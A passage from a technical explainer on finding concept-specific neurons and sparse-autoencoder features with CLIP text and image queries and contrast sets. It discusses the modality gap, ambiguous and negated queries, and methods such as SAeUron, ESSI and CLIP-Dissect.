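Some properties, such as the colour green, always belong to an object. Dreyer and colleagues suggest searching for green with pictures of green objects, or with an average of phrases such as "a photo of a green car" and "a photo of a green wall". The library treats a list of phrases as separate queries, so listing them doesn't produce this average. One workaround is to search for "green" with the templates "a photo of a {} car" and "a photo of a {} wall", where "green" replaces the braces. The empty templates describe a car and a wall without a colour, so subtracting them should remove the objects as well as the wording.

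### Why text and image scores have different scales

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. An image query lies in the same region as the component vectors, so it has a higher baseline similarity to all of them than a text query does. Text and image scores are therefore on different scales.

A simplified model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose every picture embedding is $(c+g)/\sqrt2$, where $c$ represents the picture's content and $g$ is a direction that all pictures share. Every text embedding is $(c'+h)/\sqrt2$, where $c'$ represents the content and $h$ is a direction that all texts share. All four vectors have length 1, and $g$ and $h$ are perpendicular to each other and to the content. Then

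$$\cos(\text{text},\text{picture})=\tfrac12\,c'\cdot c \qquad \cos(\text{picture}_1,\text{picture}_2)=\tfrac12\,c_1\cdot c_2+\tfrac12$$

In this model, the similarity between two pictures is 0.5 higher because both are pictures. The table shows the scores that four kinds of component would get. The last column shows the score after subtracting the component's similarity to an average of many unrelated pictures, which acts as a null query for images.

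| Component's concept examples | Text query | Image query | Image query minus image null |
|---|---|---|---|
| All show the concept | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| All show one related concept ($c_1\cdot c_2=0.4$) | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| All show one unrelated concept | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Have nothing in common | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.29 |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the correct component for the text query but all four components for the image query. Results with real embeddings are less clear-cut, and the size of the gap between text and image scores depends on the embedding model, but a user still needs separate thresholds for text and images.

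The last row shows another problem with image queries. If a component's examples have nothing in common, their contents cancel in the average and only the shared direction $g$ remains, so the component vector resembles any picture. In the model, such a component scores 0.71, slightly more than a component for a related concept. Text queries don't have this problem in the model because $g$ is perpendicular to every text.

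Subtracting an image null moves the incoherent component to the bottom of the list. Dreyer and colleagues' formula includes a null vector to remove background objects from image queries as well as irrelevant words from text, but they don't explain how to make one for images and report no test of it. A user could average the embeddings of a few hundred random pictures from the dataset behind the index or, to remove a particular background, of pictures showing similar scenes without the concept. Checking the clarity scores of the top hits is a simpler safeguard, because an incoherent component has low clarity.

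### Choosing between words and pictures

A text query is usually the better place to start. It takes seconds to write, and it names the concept without the background a photograph would include. It also makes close comparisons easier, because switching from "dog snout" to "cat snout" changes only the animal, while two sets of photographs may also differ in lighting, setting and framing.

Pictures work better than words when the embedding model hasn't learned the phrase, such as an internal product name, or when the concept has no short description. They can also show which sense of an ambiguous word the user means.

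An image query has to show the concept in a picture similar to those used to build the index. If the user photographs a watermark on a computer screen, the embedding may represent the screen more than the watermark. Crops from the dataset that supplied the concept examples are safer, although a crop that is already one of a component's examples will raise that component's score. With 30 examples per component, that crop makes up only a thirtieth of the average, and using a different picture easily avoids the effect.

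Dreyer and colleagues also allow queries that combine text and pictures, but separate text and image searches are easier to interpret. A component near the top of both lists matches both the words and the pictures. The lists are compared by rank because their scores are on different scales. Both searches use the same embedding model and index, so the same errors can affect both.

### Published searches of ResNet50v2

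Dreyer and colleagues published a series of searches of ResNet50v2, most of them showing the ten best-matching neurons for a text query. These examples show that a search can return sensible neurons, but the researchers chose the queries and didn't measure how often the results were correct.

The two best matches for "person" were neuron 1216, which the researchers describe as a "hijab" neuron, and neuron 1454, which they describe as a "dark skin" neuron. Both are much narrower than the query, which doesn't mention clothing or skin colour, so only someone who looked at the pictures would learn that the network has neurons for these attributes. The researchers point out that specialised neurons for subgroups can be legitimate, but become a concern when the classifier uses them for something unrelated.

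The order of the results also depends on MobileCLIP-S2, the embedding model that determines which pictures lie closest to the word "person". Dreyer and colleagues warn that biases in an embedding model can distort an analysis. An auditor interested in fairness should therefore search for specific attributes as well as for "person", and shouldn't assume that the top two neurons are the network's main neurons for people.

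The search for "watermark" gave the result described at the start. A search for "bioluminescence" returned neurons for glowing organisms, although ImageNet has no category of that name. The researchers suggest using specific queries like these to check whether a network has learned what a task requires, as they later do with signs of melanoma.

"Hamburg" is a more doubtful case. The researchers present the results as an abstract representation of an entire city, with maritime and harbour-like features. A simpler explanation is that the network has neurons for harbours and ships, and the embedding model associates Hamburg with harbours. ResNet50v2 was trained to sort pictures into ImageNet categories, none of which is a city, so distinguishing Hamburg from Rotterdam would have been of little use. Searching for "harbour" and "Rotterdam" would help test this. If the same neurons rank highest,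 with scores similar to or higher than those for "Hamburg", then "harbour" is the better description.

The researchers also compared "animal snout" with "dog snout" and "cat snout", and found that the search could distinguish the general concept from the specific ones. Such a comparison is more informative than a single query, because a neuron for dog snouts may also rank high for "animal snout". If the neuron is specific to dogs, it should score higher for "dog snout" than for "animal snout", and clearly higher than for "cat snout". This comparison requires alignment scores from the paper's formula, because the library's scores have a different scale for each phrase.

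Another set of searches looked for "human face" in the last feature layer of six classifiers: VGG13, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet50v2 and ResNet101v2. The query, templates and embedding model were the same each time, so the scores are easier to compare than scores for different phrases. Still, a low top score could mean that the network has no neuron for faces or that it has only a polysemantic one.

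## Queries with more than one meaning

A word or photograph often has meanings the user doesn't intend. The search still returns a ranked list, but some components on it match those meanings.

### Words with two senses

The label list that Dreyer and colleagues used to describe ResNet50v2 has "mouse" under both animals and objects, and "comb", "scale" and "horn" under both objects and animal parts. The embedding model produces the same vector for both entries of a word, so the similarity can't show whether a neuron labelled "mouse" belongs with the animals or the objects. The list avoids this problem for some other words, for example by calling the fruit "orange" and the colour "orange color".

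A simple model shows how such a word affects a ranking. Suppose that $u$ is the embedding of the animal and $w$ the embedding of the computer device, that they are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the query "mouse" lies midway between them:

$$q=\frac{u+w}{\sqrt2},\qquad \cos(q,u)=\cos(q,w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71$$

A component for either sense alone scores 0.71. If a polysemantic component's examples are half rodents and half devices, their average also lies midway between the two senses. The component therefore scores 1.00 and ranks first, although it is a poor match for either sense. The table also includes a query with four times as much weight on $u$ (the animal) as on $w$, and one that names the animal explicitly.

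| Component's concept examples | "mouse", equal senses | "mouse", leaning 4 to 1 | Animal sense named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Computer mice | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Half of each | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

In this model, the mixed component ranks first unless one sense has more than about 2.4 times the weight of the other. Above that ratio, the top components appear to match only the more common sense, but components for the rarer sense rank so low that the user will probably never see them.

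Some evidence suggests that CLIP combines senses in this way. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, studied why image generators sometimes draw both an animal and a baseball bat when the prompt says "bat". They used Stable Diffusion, which encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. When they gave it the average of two encoded words, such as "goat" and "crown", 41.5% of the images contained both things, although they only counted pairs they had already seen combine. They then estimated a direction for each sense of words such as "bat" and "bass", and could change which sense the generator drew by editing a word's encoding along these directions.

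White and Cotterell's results don't fit the simple model exactly. If an ambiguous word were the sum of its senses, its encoding would point partly along both sense directions, but they found that ambiguous uses mostly pointed away from both. They also studied the encoding of one word within a sentence, while a search uses a single vector for the whole text. The model is therefore useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it won't predict actual scores.

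The usual sign that a query has two meanings is that the top hits' pictures fall into two unrelated groups, either across components or within a single component. The remedy is to state the intended meaning in the query, as in "A photo of a bat used in sports" or "A bat hanging upside down", two examples from *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026), a review of work on ambiguous words and pictures.

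Even when a query names the intended sense, CLIP often chooses the wrong picture. Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting*, tested CLIP on 463 short phrases such as "bank erosion", each with ten candidate pictures. Every phrase included a word that pointed to the sense, but plain CLIP chose the right picture only 58.1% of the time. Averaging several short prompts, such as "a photo of bank erosion" and "bank related to erosion", raised this to 62.5%, or about 20 more phrases matched correctly. Some of the gain may come from the choice of CLIP version, since the full system's accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 62.2% across three versions.

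Longer explanations did no better. Mixing in a dictionary definition gave an accuracy of at most 59.0%, and using the definition alone gave 46.2%, probably because the program often picked the wrong definition. Translating the phrases into Spanish, French or German, which might have forced a choice between senses, lowered accuracy. A short phrase such as "computer mouse" is therefore a better query for a component search than a dictionary definition.

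*OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023) reports that CLIP favours the more common sense of a word, and that adding context sometimes doesn't change this. Putting the informative words first may also help. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that CLIP's text encoders make better use of early words than late ones. However, it tested captions of about 47 tokens with whole sentences of padding in front, so the effect on a three-word query is probably small.

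### Broad and abstract queries

"Animal" has one main sense but covers many kinds of animal. Suppose its embedding is an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular vectors, one for each kind. A component that responds equally to $k$ of these kinds then has a similarity of $\sqrt{k/n}$ to the query. With 16 kinds, a component for dogs alone scores 0.25, while a component for four unrelated kinds scores 0.50. Real animals share fur, eyes and legs, so the differences are smaller in practice, but a component with varied examples still ranks higher for a broad query than a specialised one. The query "dog snout" is therefore better than "animal" for finding out whether a network has neurons for dog snouts.

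A query can also be narrower than any concept in the network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the Komondor, a dog breed with a white, mop-like coat. A ResNet50 learned a mop-like concept that it uses to recognise both Komondors and mops, while the more extensively trained ResNet50v2 learned a separate concept for the breed. A search for "Komondor" might find the right component in both networks, but the query would not reveal that the ResNet50 component also responds to mops.

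The right breadth therefore depends on the network, and the user rarely knows it in advance. The user can instead search at several levels, such as "animal", "dog" and "dog snout", and see where a component scores highest. The researchers' grouping of neurons for the "ox" category has similar levels, from "physical" through "body parts" and "head" down to "horns", which has three neurons. Searching at several levels only narrows down the description, and tests on new pictures, described later, can penalise a description that is still too broad or too narrow.

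Abstract queries such as "deception" are harder because no single visible thing or pattern of text corresponds to them. A picture of deception might show a mask, a forged banknote or a card trick. In a language model, one feature might respond to the word "lie", another to news about fraud and a third to a character misleading someone. A one-word query does not distinguish between these.

CLIP also handles abstract words poorly. According to *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1*, it does best with pictures that directly show the thing described, and worse with emotions, actions and events. For "blue mood", it picked a picture of the word "blue" on a blue background. An abstract query may likewise return components that respond to lettering.

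Scores for abstract and concrete queries aren't comparable either. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that CLIP scores are higher for words that are more concrete, more frequent or more ambiguous. Dreyer and colleagues also note that neurons for highly abstract concepts tend to have lower alignment scores. If "deception" gets a lower top score than "horn", this is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks anything related to deception.

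It is better to replace an abstract query with things that a picture can show. In their audit of the "ox" category, Dreyer and colleagues used queries such as "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body". For deception, a user might try "person wearing a mask" and "forged signature". A hit is evidence of a component for masks or signatures, and the user needs a separate argument to connect that component to deception.

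### Combinations

The phrase "red cube and blue sphere" has only one meaning, but CLIP matches it to pictures almost as if it were an unordered list of words. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on pictures of two objects, pairing each picture with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' colours or textures. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time for coloured shapes and 50% to 51% of the time for two sets of animal pictures (guessing would give 50%).

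The researchers then checked whether the embeddings contained information about which colour or texture belonged to which object. They trained a linear probe for each object to predict its colour or texture from the embedding of the whole picture or caption, and tested it on combinations left out of training. The probes were right for 95% to 99% of pictures and at least 99% of captions. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to represent which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders were right for 66% of pictures and 85% of captions, so the evidence that CLIP links colours to objects is stronger for pictures than for text.

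CLIP's embeddings therefore record which colour belongs to which object, but the cosine similarity between a text and a picture hardly reflects it. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix to multiply the text embeddings before the comparison. Accuracy on the coloured shapes rose from near chance to 95%. A user could apply such a matrix to text queries without rebuilding the index. However, the matrix slightly worsened the recognition of single objects, which most component searches depend on.

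Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, are more pessimistic. They argue that if a model gives each text and picture one vector and compares them by cosine similarity, it can't represent basic content correctly and also keep track of which attribute belongs to which object. Their proof starts from the assumption that an attribute shifts every object's embedding in the same direction. If $c$ and $s$ stand for a car and a ball, and $r$ and $b$ for the shifts that make an object red or black, then

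$$(c+r)+(s+b)=(c+b)+(s+r)$$

The left side is a red car with a black ball, and the right side is a black car with a red ball. The sums are identical, so no later calculation could tell them apart. Kang and colleagues argue that this result holds despite random deviations from the assumption, but the success of the probes suggests that CLIP's deviations are regular enough to carry the information. The disagreement matters little for plain cosine search, because a text query and its swapped version will produce similar rankings either way. Spatial relations are also unreliable. Kang and colleagues found that a standard CLIP model scored 31.9% on a four-way test of one object's position relative to another, compared with 25% for guessing.

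Averaging can also hide whether a neuron responds to two objects together or to each one separately. Kang and colleagues derive that the embedding of two objects together should be the sum of their separate embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Suppose dogs have the embedding $u$ and balls have a perpendicular embedding $w$. One neuron responds only to dogs with balls, so all its examples have the embedding $(u+w)/\sqrt2$. Another responds to any dog and to any ball. Half of its examples have the embedding $u$ and half have $w$, so their average points in the same direction as the first neuron's. A query for "dog with a ball" then gives both neurons a score of 1.00. Looking at the pictures would distinguish them, and so would their clarity scores. With 30 examples each, clarity is 1.00 for the first neuron and 0.48 for the second.

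Image queries may help with the problem of swapped attributes, because picture embeddings record which colour goes with which object. This information can survive averaging, since a linear probe's score for an average of embeddings is the average of its scores for each one. The component vector therefore keeps the pairing if every crop shows a red cube beside a blue sphere, but loses it if half the crops show the colours the other way round.

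Still, plain image queries probably help only a little. Cosine similarity depends on everything in the embedding, and the pairing of colours with shapes may be a small part of it. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere could therefore match components for a blue cube and a red sphere almost as well as the correct ones. The pairing is also harder to read in crowded pictures. In Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, the probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

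A more promising method is to run a second image query with the colours swapped and subtract its scores from those of the first. The objects and colours mostly cancel, which leaves the pairing of colour with object. Koishigarina and colleagues worked with single pictures, not averages over a component's crops, so it is not yet known how well this works on component vectors.

### Negation

A search for "photograph without a watermark" will probably return watermark components. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP multiple-choice questions with four possible descriptions of each picture. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer described something present, but only 3% of the time when it described something absent. CLIP did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because it tends to choose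 any description that mentions an object in the picture, such as "this image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

The training data is a likely cause, since negation occurs in at most 0.7% of captions, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's text encoder does register negation. A linear classifier could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy, using activations from one of the encoder's layers. The classifier may only have detected words such as "no", so this result alone doesn't show that the encoder registers what the "no" applies to. But when the researchers shifted the activations along the classifier's direction, the share of negated queries with a correct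 top picture rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, which suggests that the direction carries some usable information.

Negated queries are also poorly suited to component search. A component that responded to the absence of watermarks would have ordinary pictures as its concept examples. Someone who wants dog components that have nothing to do with grass can search for "dog" and "grass" separately and drop the components that rank high for both. *SpaceVLM* (2025) gives this approach some support, finding that CLIP's embeddings of one concept form compact clusters that a similarity threshold can separate from the rest. Putting "without" in a template is especially unhelpful because the null query would contain it too, so the subtraction would remove much of its effect.

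### Photographs that show several things

A photograph of a dog may also show grass, outdoor light and a particular breed, and its embedding can reflect all of them. In *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021), CLIP matched photographs with one-word labels and chose the scene label over an object label 63% of the time. It tended to choose the object label when the object dominated the foreground. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) likewise concludes that CLIP encodes the most prominent object together with its surroundings.

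An image query may barely represent the object the user cares about. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs of two objects, and all of them did worse when the main object was away from the centre. One of OpenAI's CLIP models chose the answer that named both objects for 62.9% of pictures with the main object at the centre and 31.9% of pictures with it elsewhere. The researchers also expressed image embeddings as weighted sums of word embeddings. For a photograph with a dog at the centre and a table, "table" had a weight of 0.121 and "dog" had 0.034. With the dog near the edge, "table" rose to 0.145 and "dog" was no longer among the top eight words. Using either photograph as a query would therefore mainly search for tables.

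This is another reason to crop query pictures closely around the concept. Cropping also helps because CLIP's standard image preparation keeps only a central square, which can cut off an object at the edge of a wide photograph. Chew and colleagues found that drawing a red circle around the dog brought "dog" back into the list, but with a weight of only 0.005. Cropping is the better choice for component search because the index consists of crops without red circles.

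Cropping can't remove the dog's breed or the lighting, so the query still needs varied pictures. A query for dogs in general should use pictures of different breeds in different places, while a query for Labradors should use only pictures of Labradors, in varied places and lighting. Extra views of the same photograph are unlikely to substitute well for varied pictures. When Bhattacharya and colleagues averaged 28 altered views of each candidate picture, accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 58.1% for plain CLIP.

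If all the available pictures share a background, the user can build the image null from contrast images, which show similar scenes without the concept. The table uses perpendicular embeddings for dogs and grass and leaves out the direction that all picture embeddings share.

| Component's concept examples | Dog-on-grass query | Grass contrast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on varied backgrounds | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
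| Grass | 0.71 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| Dogs on grass | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Without the contrast, the component for dogs on grass ranks first, and the dog and grass components tie. Subtracting the contrast puts the dog component first and the grass component last. It also lowers the score of the component for dogs on grass. That component may interest an auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on backgrounds, so both lists are worth keeping. A search for components for one breed should use contrast images that show other breeds in similar places.

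### A procedure for testing a query

The same routine works for all of these ambiguities. The example is a search for components that respond to computer mice.

1. Write down what would count as a match, such as "responds to computer mice, with or without a keyboard nearby".
2. Write three to five paraphrases that name the sense, such as "computer mouse" and "wireless mouse".
3. Write near-miss queries, which describe things that the search could confuse with the concept. These might include the other sense ("small rodent"), objects that often appear with it ("computer keyboard") and a broader term ("electronic device"). For a combination, include the swapped version.
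4. Run all the queries with the same index, embedding model and templates, and compare the rankings. A component near the top for most paraphrases is a better candidate than one that tops a single list.
5. For each candidate, subtract its highest similarity to a near miss from its average similarity to the paraphrases.
6. Look at the candidates' concept examples, and check the clarity of any that seem to match two things.
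7. Record every query, including those that found nothing, along with the templates, the embedding model and the layers searched.

Here is how step 5 might look, with invented similarities and two of the near misses:

| Component's concept examples | "mouse" | "computer mouse" | "wireless mouse" | "small rodent" | "computer keyboard" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer mice | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
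| Desks with keyboards | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Computer mice and rodents | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A search for the bare word "mouse" ranks the mixed component first. The paraphrases rank the right component first, but the desk component second. Only the keyboard query shows what the desk component responds to.

The margin works with plain cosine similarities, but not with the SemanticLens library's template-based scores, whose scale changes from phrase to phrase. Some phrases also score higher than others with nearly every component, so the margin is more useful for comparing components than as a fixed threshold.

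The record in step 7 matters because trying more queries makes a chance match more likely. If each of twenty unrelated queries had a 5% chance of producing a convincing false match, the chance of at least one would be 64%. A reader who sees only the successful query can't account for this.

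## Searching by running examples through the model

A user can rank components by how strongly they respond to chosen examples, instead of comparing a query with stored vectors. This works on both language models and image models, but the ranking depends heavily on the choice of examples.

### One text or picture at a time

The simplest version needs only one input. On Neuronpedia, a user pastes in a text, and the site runs it through a language model and lists the sparse-autoencoder features that activated most. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every feature has a separate activation for each token. By default, the site sorts the features by their highest activation on any token. If the user selects particular tokens, the site instead sorts the features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. The user can also limit the list to certain layers.

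The site's documentation gives an example of a search using a sentence about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. When the user selects the tokens of the title, the top result is a feature that activates on the word "Great". Selecting tokens narrows the search to one part of the text, but it doesn't specify whether the user means the novel or the ordinary words in its title.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used single prompts to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They had trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on its middle layer, far too many to inspect one by one. For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features responded to:

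1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

All five features fit the token, but only the first represents the bridge itself. Written descriptions made such lists of features much quicker to read.

The results are often less useful than this. Templeton and colleagues found that the most active features frequently related to punctuation, grammar or particular words. Several activated strongly on the marker that opens every text, and others on many pictures regardless of their content.

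This happens because a single input doesn't show how a component responds to other inputs. If one component activates at 10 on every input, and another activates at 5 on the concept and 0 on everything else, the first always ranks higher. Dividing each activation by the component's average over ordinary inputs would correct this, but requires recording activations on many other inputs.

A feature's activation is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California helped produce the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. When the researchers switched off features individually, only three of the ten most active were among the ten with the largest effect. They call the example somewhat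 cherry-picked, but it shows that a user who reads only the ten most active features can miss others that influence the answer.

### Adding examples without the concept

The usual remedy is to add inputs that lack the concept. Templeton and colleagues often kept only the features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a second set of "negative" prompts. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for example to get varied stories about AIs that pretend to be good. Fewer than 300 of the 34 million features were active on an average token, so even one prompt ruled out nearly all of them.

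Negative examples were especially important for pictures. The researchers gave the model a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed every feature that was also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. The top remaining feature was the Golden Gate Bridge feature they had already studied in text. The next three were two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

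The bridge feature was also the most active one, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. The autoencoder had learned its features from text alone, but some also responded to pictures. For example, a feature for discussions of software backdoors responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. For models that accept both text and pictures, searching with both is a good way to rule out features that only detect a word.

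Requiring a feature to activate on every positive example is strict. A feature that activates on 90% of texts about a concept has only a 35% chance of activating on all ten texts in a set. With larger sets, it makes more sense to count how often each feature activates.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, did this to find features for personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter language model. For each trait, they had another model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair begin with the same situation, such as facing a presentation tomorrow, but one continues with worry and the other with calm. The topic and most of the grammar are therefore the same on both sides, and features for them should activate about equally often. For each feature $i$, the researchers took the highest activation $f_i$ over all tokens in a sentence and calculated

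$$\Delta_i=\bigl|P(f_i>0\mid \text{high in trait})-P(f_i>0\mid \text{low in trait})\bigr|$$

They kept a feature if its two counts differed by more than 80 out of 500 and it was active on more than 20% of the sentences on at least one side. Because they used the absolute difference, the list includes features for both ends of a trait.

The search needs many examples because it tests so many features. With 500 sentences on each side, an unrelated feature that activates on a random half of all sentences has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold of 16 percentage points. With 20 on each side, the chance is about 27%, so a search of a million such features would return about 270,000 false matches.

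Zhang and colleagues also reworded all the sentences and repeated the count. The selected features still passed, although some only narrowly. One for conscientiousness was active on 349 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring sentences, while one for openness was active on 208 and 113.

A feature can be active much more often on sentences that show a trait without affecting what the model writes. One feature was active on 88.4% of conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the others, but strengthening or weakening it hardly changed the model's answers. Psychologists reviewed the answers produced by adjusting 723 candidate features and accepted only 138 of the features as valid controls for a trait. The rest may still be good detectors of something in the sentences, so the low success rate applies only to finding controls.

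### Comparing shares of activation

Counting ignores how strongly a component activates, which is a problem for components that are always slightly active. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used a score based on strength to find features for objects and artistic styles in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They wanted to block those features so that the generator would stop drawing the object or style. If $\mu_i(C)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on examples with the concept, and $\mu_i(N)$ its average on examples without it, the score is

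$$s_i=\frac{\mu_i(C)}{\sum_j \mu_j(C)}-\frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(N)}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in one set. Cywiński and Deja explain that the division keeps features active on many concepts from dominating the ranking. More precisely, the division corrects for one set having more total activation, and the subtraction cancels out features with the same share of activation in both sets.

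The table compares the scores on four invented components. Activations add up to 120 on an average example with the concept and 100 on an average example without it.

| Component | Active on (with / without) | Average activation (with / without) | Difference in frequency | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100% / 100% | 12 / 10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Always active, stronger on the concept | 100% / 100% | 9 / 4 | 0.00 | 0.035 |
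| Specific and strong | 90% / 5% | 1.5 / 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| Specific and weak | 95% / 2% | 0.1 / 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.001 |

Sorting by average activation on the concept puts the common component first, while both contrast scores put it at the bottom. The difference in frequency misses the component that is always active, and the difference in share almost misses the weak one. Both scores use the same recorded activations, so a user can calculate both and examine the top of each list.

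Cywiński and Deja calculated their score separately for each step of image generation, using 80 prompts for each of 20 objects. Most features scored close to zero, and their method selected an average of 1.9 features per object. A simple classifier could identify the object from these features with high accuracy at most steps. However, the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, so a feature that helps tell objects apart is not necessarily specific to one of them. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that SAeUron's autoencoders may spread a single concept over several features, which is a reason to examine more than the top-scoring feature.

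Every contrast score can rank a feature highly for responding to any difference between the positive and negative sets. If the positive texts are stories about deception and the negative texts are recipes, the top features may respond to stories rather than deception. No score can separate the concept from something else that appears in every positive example and no negative one.

### ESSI: separating an object from its background

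Pictures of an object have backgrounds, and a contrast between whole pictures includes them. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, reduces this problem by outlining the object first. The name stands for Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification, and the method finds sparse-autoencoder features for a named object in the image generator SDXL-Turbo. It works as follows:

1. **Make examples.** The generator draws 25 pictures of each of 20 objects, such as dogs, towers and flames, and the program saves the activations of the layer under study. The layer has a grid of positions, each corresponding to a patch of the picture.
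2. **Outline the object.** SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a user names, marks the object in each picture. A patch counts as "inside" if the object covers more than half of it.
3. **Rank the features.** ESSI uses SAeUron's score but averages only over the patches inside the outlines. It therefore compares dogs with other objects, and not dogs on grass with towers under a blue sky.
4. **Choose how many to keep.** The program trains a linear classifier on the dog pictures to tell patches inside the outline from patches outside it, using every feature. It then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features with which a new classifier reaches 95% of that accuracy on held-out pictures.

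The last step uses a binary search over at most 64 features. If 32 features are enough, the program tries 16, and if 16 are too few, it tries 24. This takes about six classifiers instead of 64, but it works reliably only if accuracy never falls as features are added. Baker records every number tried so users can check this.

The 95% target is relative to the full classifier's accuracy, so if the full classifier is right for 96% of patches, the smaller one needs 91.2%. This target can be too easy to meet for small objects. If an object covers 8% of the patches, a classifier that always predicts "background" is right for 92% of them and meets the target without using any features. The selected set of features could then be too small to represent the object.

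To test the selected features, Baker used them to remove objects from images and to insert them. ESSI sets the strength of each edit without generating any images. For removal, it weakens or reverses the selected features until a second classifier, applied directly to the layer's activations, detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. For insertion, it adds the features' directions until a similar classifier detects the object in at least 95% of the patches. A slower alternative is to generate many edited images and keep the removal strength that works best. Baker also tried that strength, with its sign reversed, for insertion.

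The removal score is the average of the share of target pictures in which an image classifier no longer recognises the object and the share of other pictures in which it still recognises the object shown. Leaving every picture unchanged scores about 0.5. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's output for the inserted object, divided by the average change for the other objects. The table gives the results at the layer where ESSI worked best.

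| Method | Operations to choose features, per object (trillions) | Removal, quick strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, quick strength | Insertion, searched strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 27.8 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 27.8 | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 27.9 | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 250,000 | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
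| CASL | 56,300 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Adaptive thresholding repeatedly trains a classifier and drops the features with the smallest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the set of features of a given size that classifies best. Both methods come from earlier work on language models. CASL trains a separate map from features to edits. Baker used CASL on a different kind of generator than its developers did, which may explain its poor results.

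ESSI chooses features with about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron. On a processor that performs 300 trillion operations a second, ESSI would take about a tenth of a second and SAeUron 14 minutes, although real programs run more slowly. The difference matters mainly when there are hundreds of objects to process.

However, ESSI's best scores depend on the slower search for a strength, which takes another 30,600 trillion operations. With that search included, ESSI still needs only about one-eighth as much computation as SAeUron, whose figure already includes its own strength search. SAeUron still removes objects best. With searched strengths, it removed the object from 94% of target pictures, compared with 83% for ESSI. The two older probing methods need as little computation as ESSI, and adaptive thresholding inserts objects better when all of them use the quick strength.

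Scores for individual objects differ widely from the averages. With searched strengths, ESSI scored 1.00 for removing butterflies and frogs but only 0.51 for people, which is almost the same as doing nothing. SAeUron scored 0.87 for people, so the autoencoder had features that affected them. The insertion score also has a weakness. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, so an edit that made a picture look less like a dog could score well for inserting dogs.

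Baker's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outlines, since ESSI and SAeUron also differ in how they choose the number of features. Using outlines still makes sense when the same background appears in most pictures of an object, but they don't help with an artistic style or any other concept that doesn't occupy a particular part of the picture.

### CLIP-Dissect: comparing patterns over a dataset

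Contrast sets require someone to decide which examples contain the concept, whereas CLIP-Dissect uses scores from CLIP instead. Oikarinen and Weng designed it to label neurons, but the same scores can be used to search for them. The program uses CLIP to score each picture in an unlabelled dataset against every word on a list, and records each neuron's average activation on each picture. A neuron matches "watermark" if the pictures that activate it are the ones that score highly for that word.

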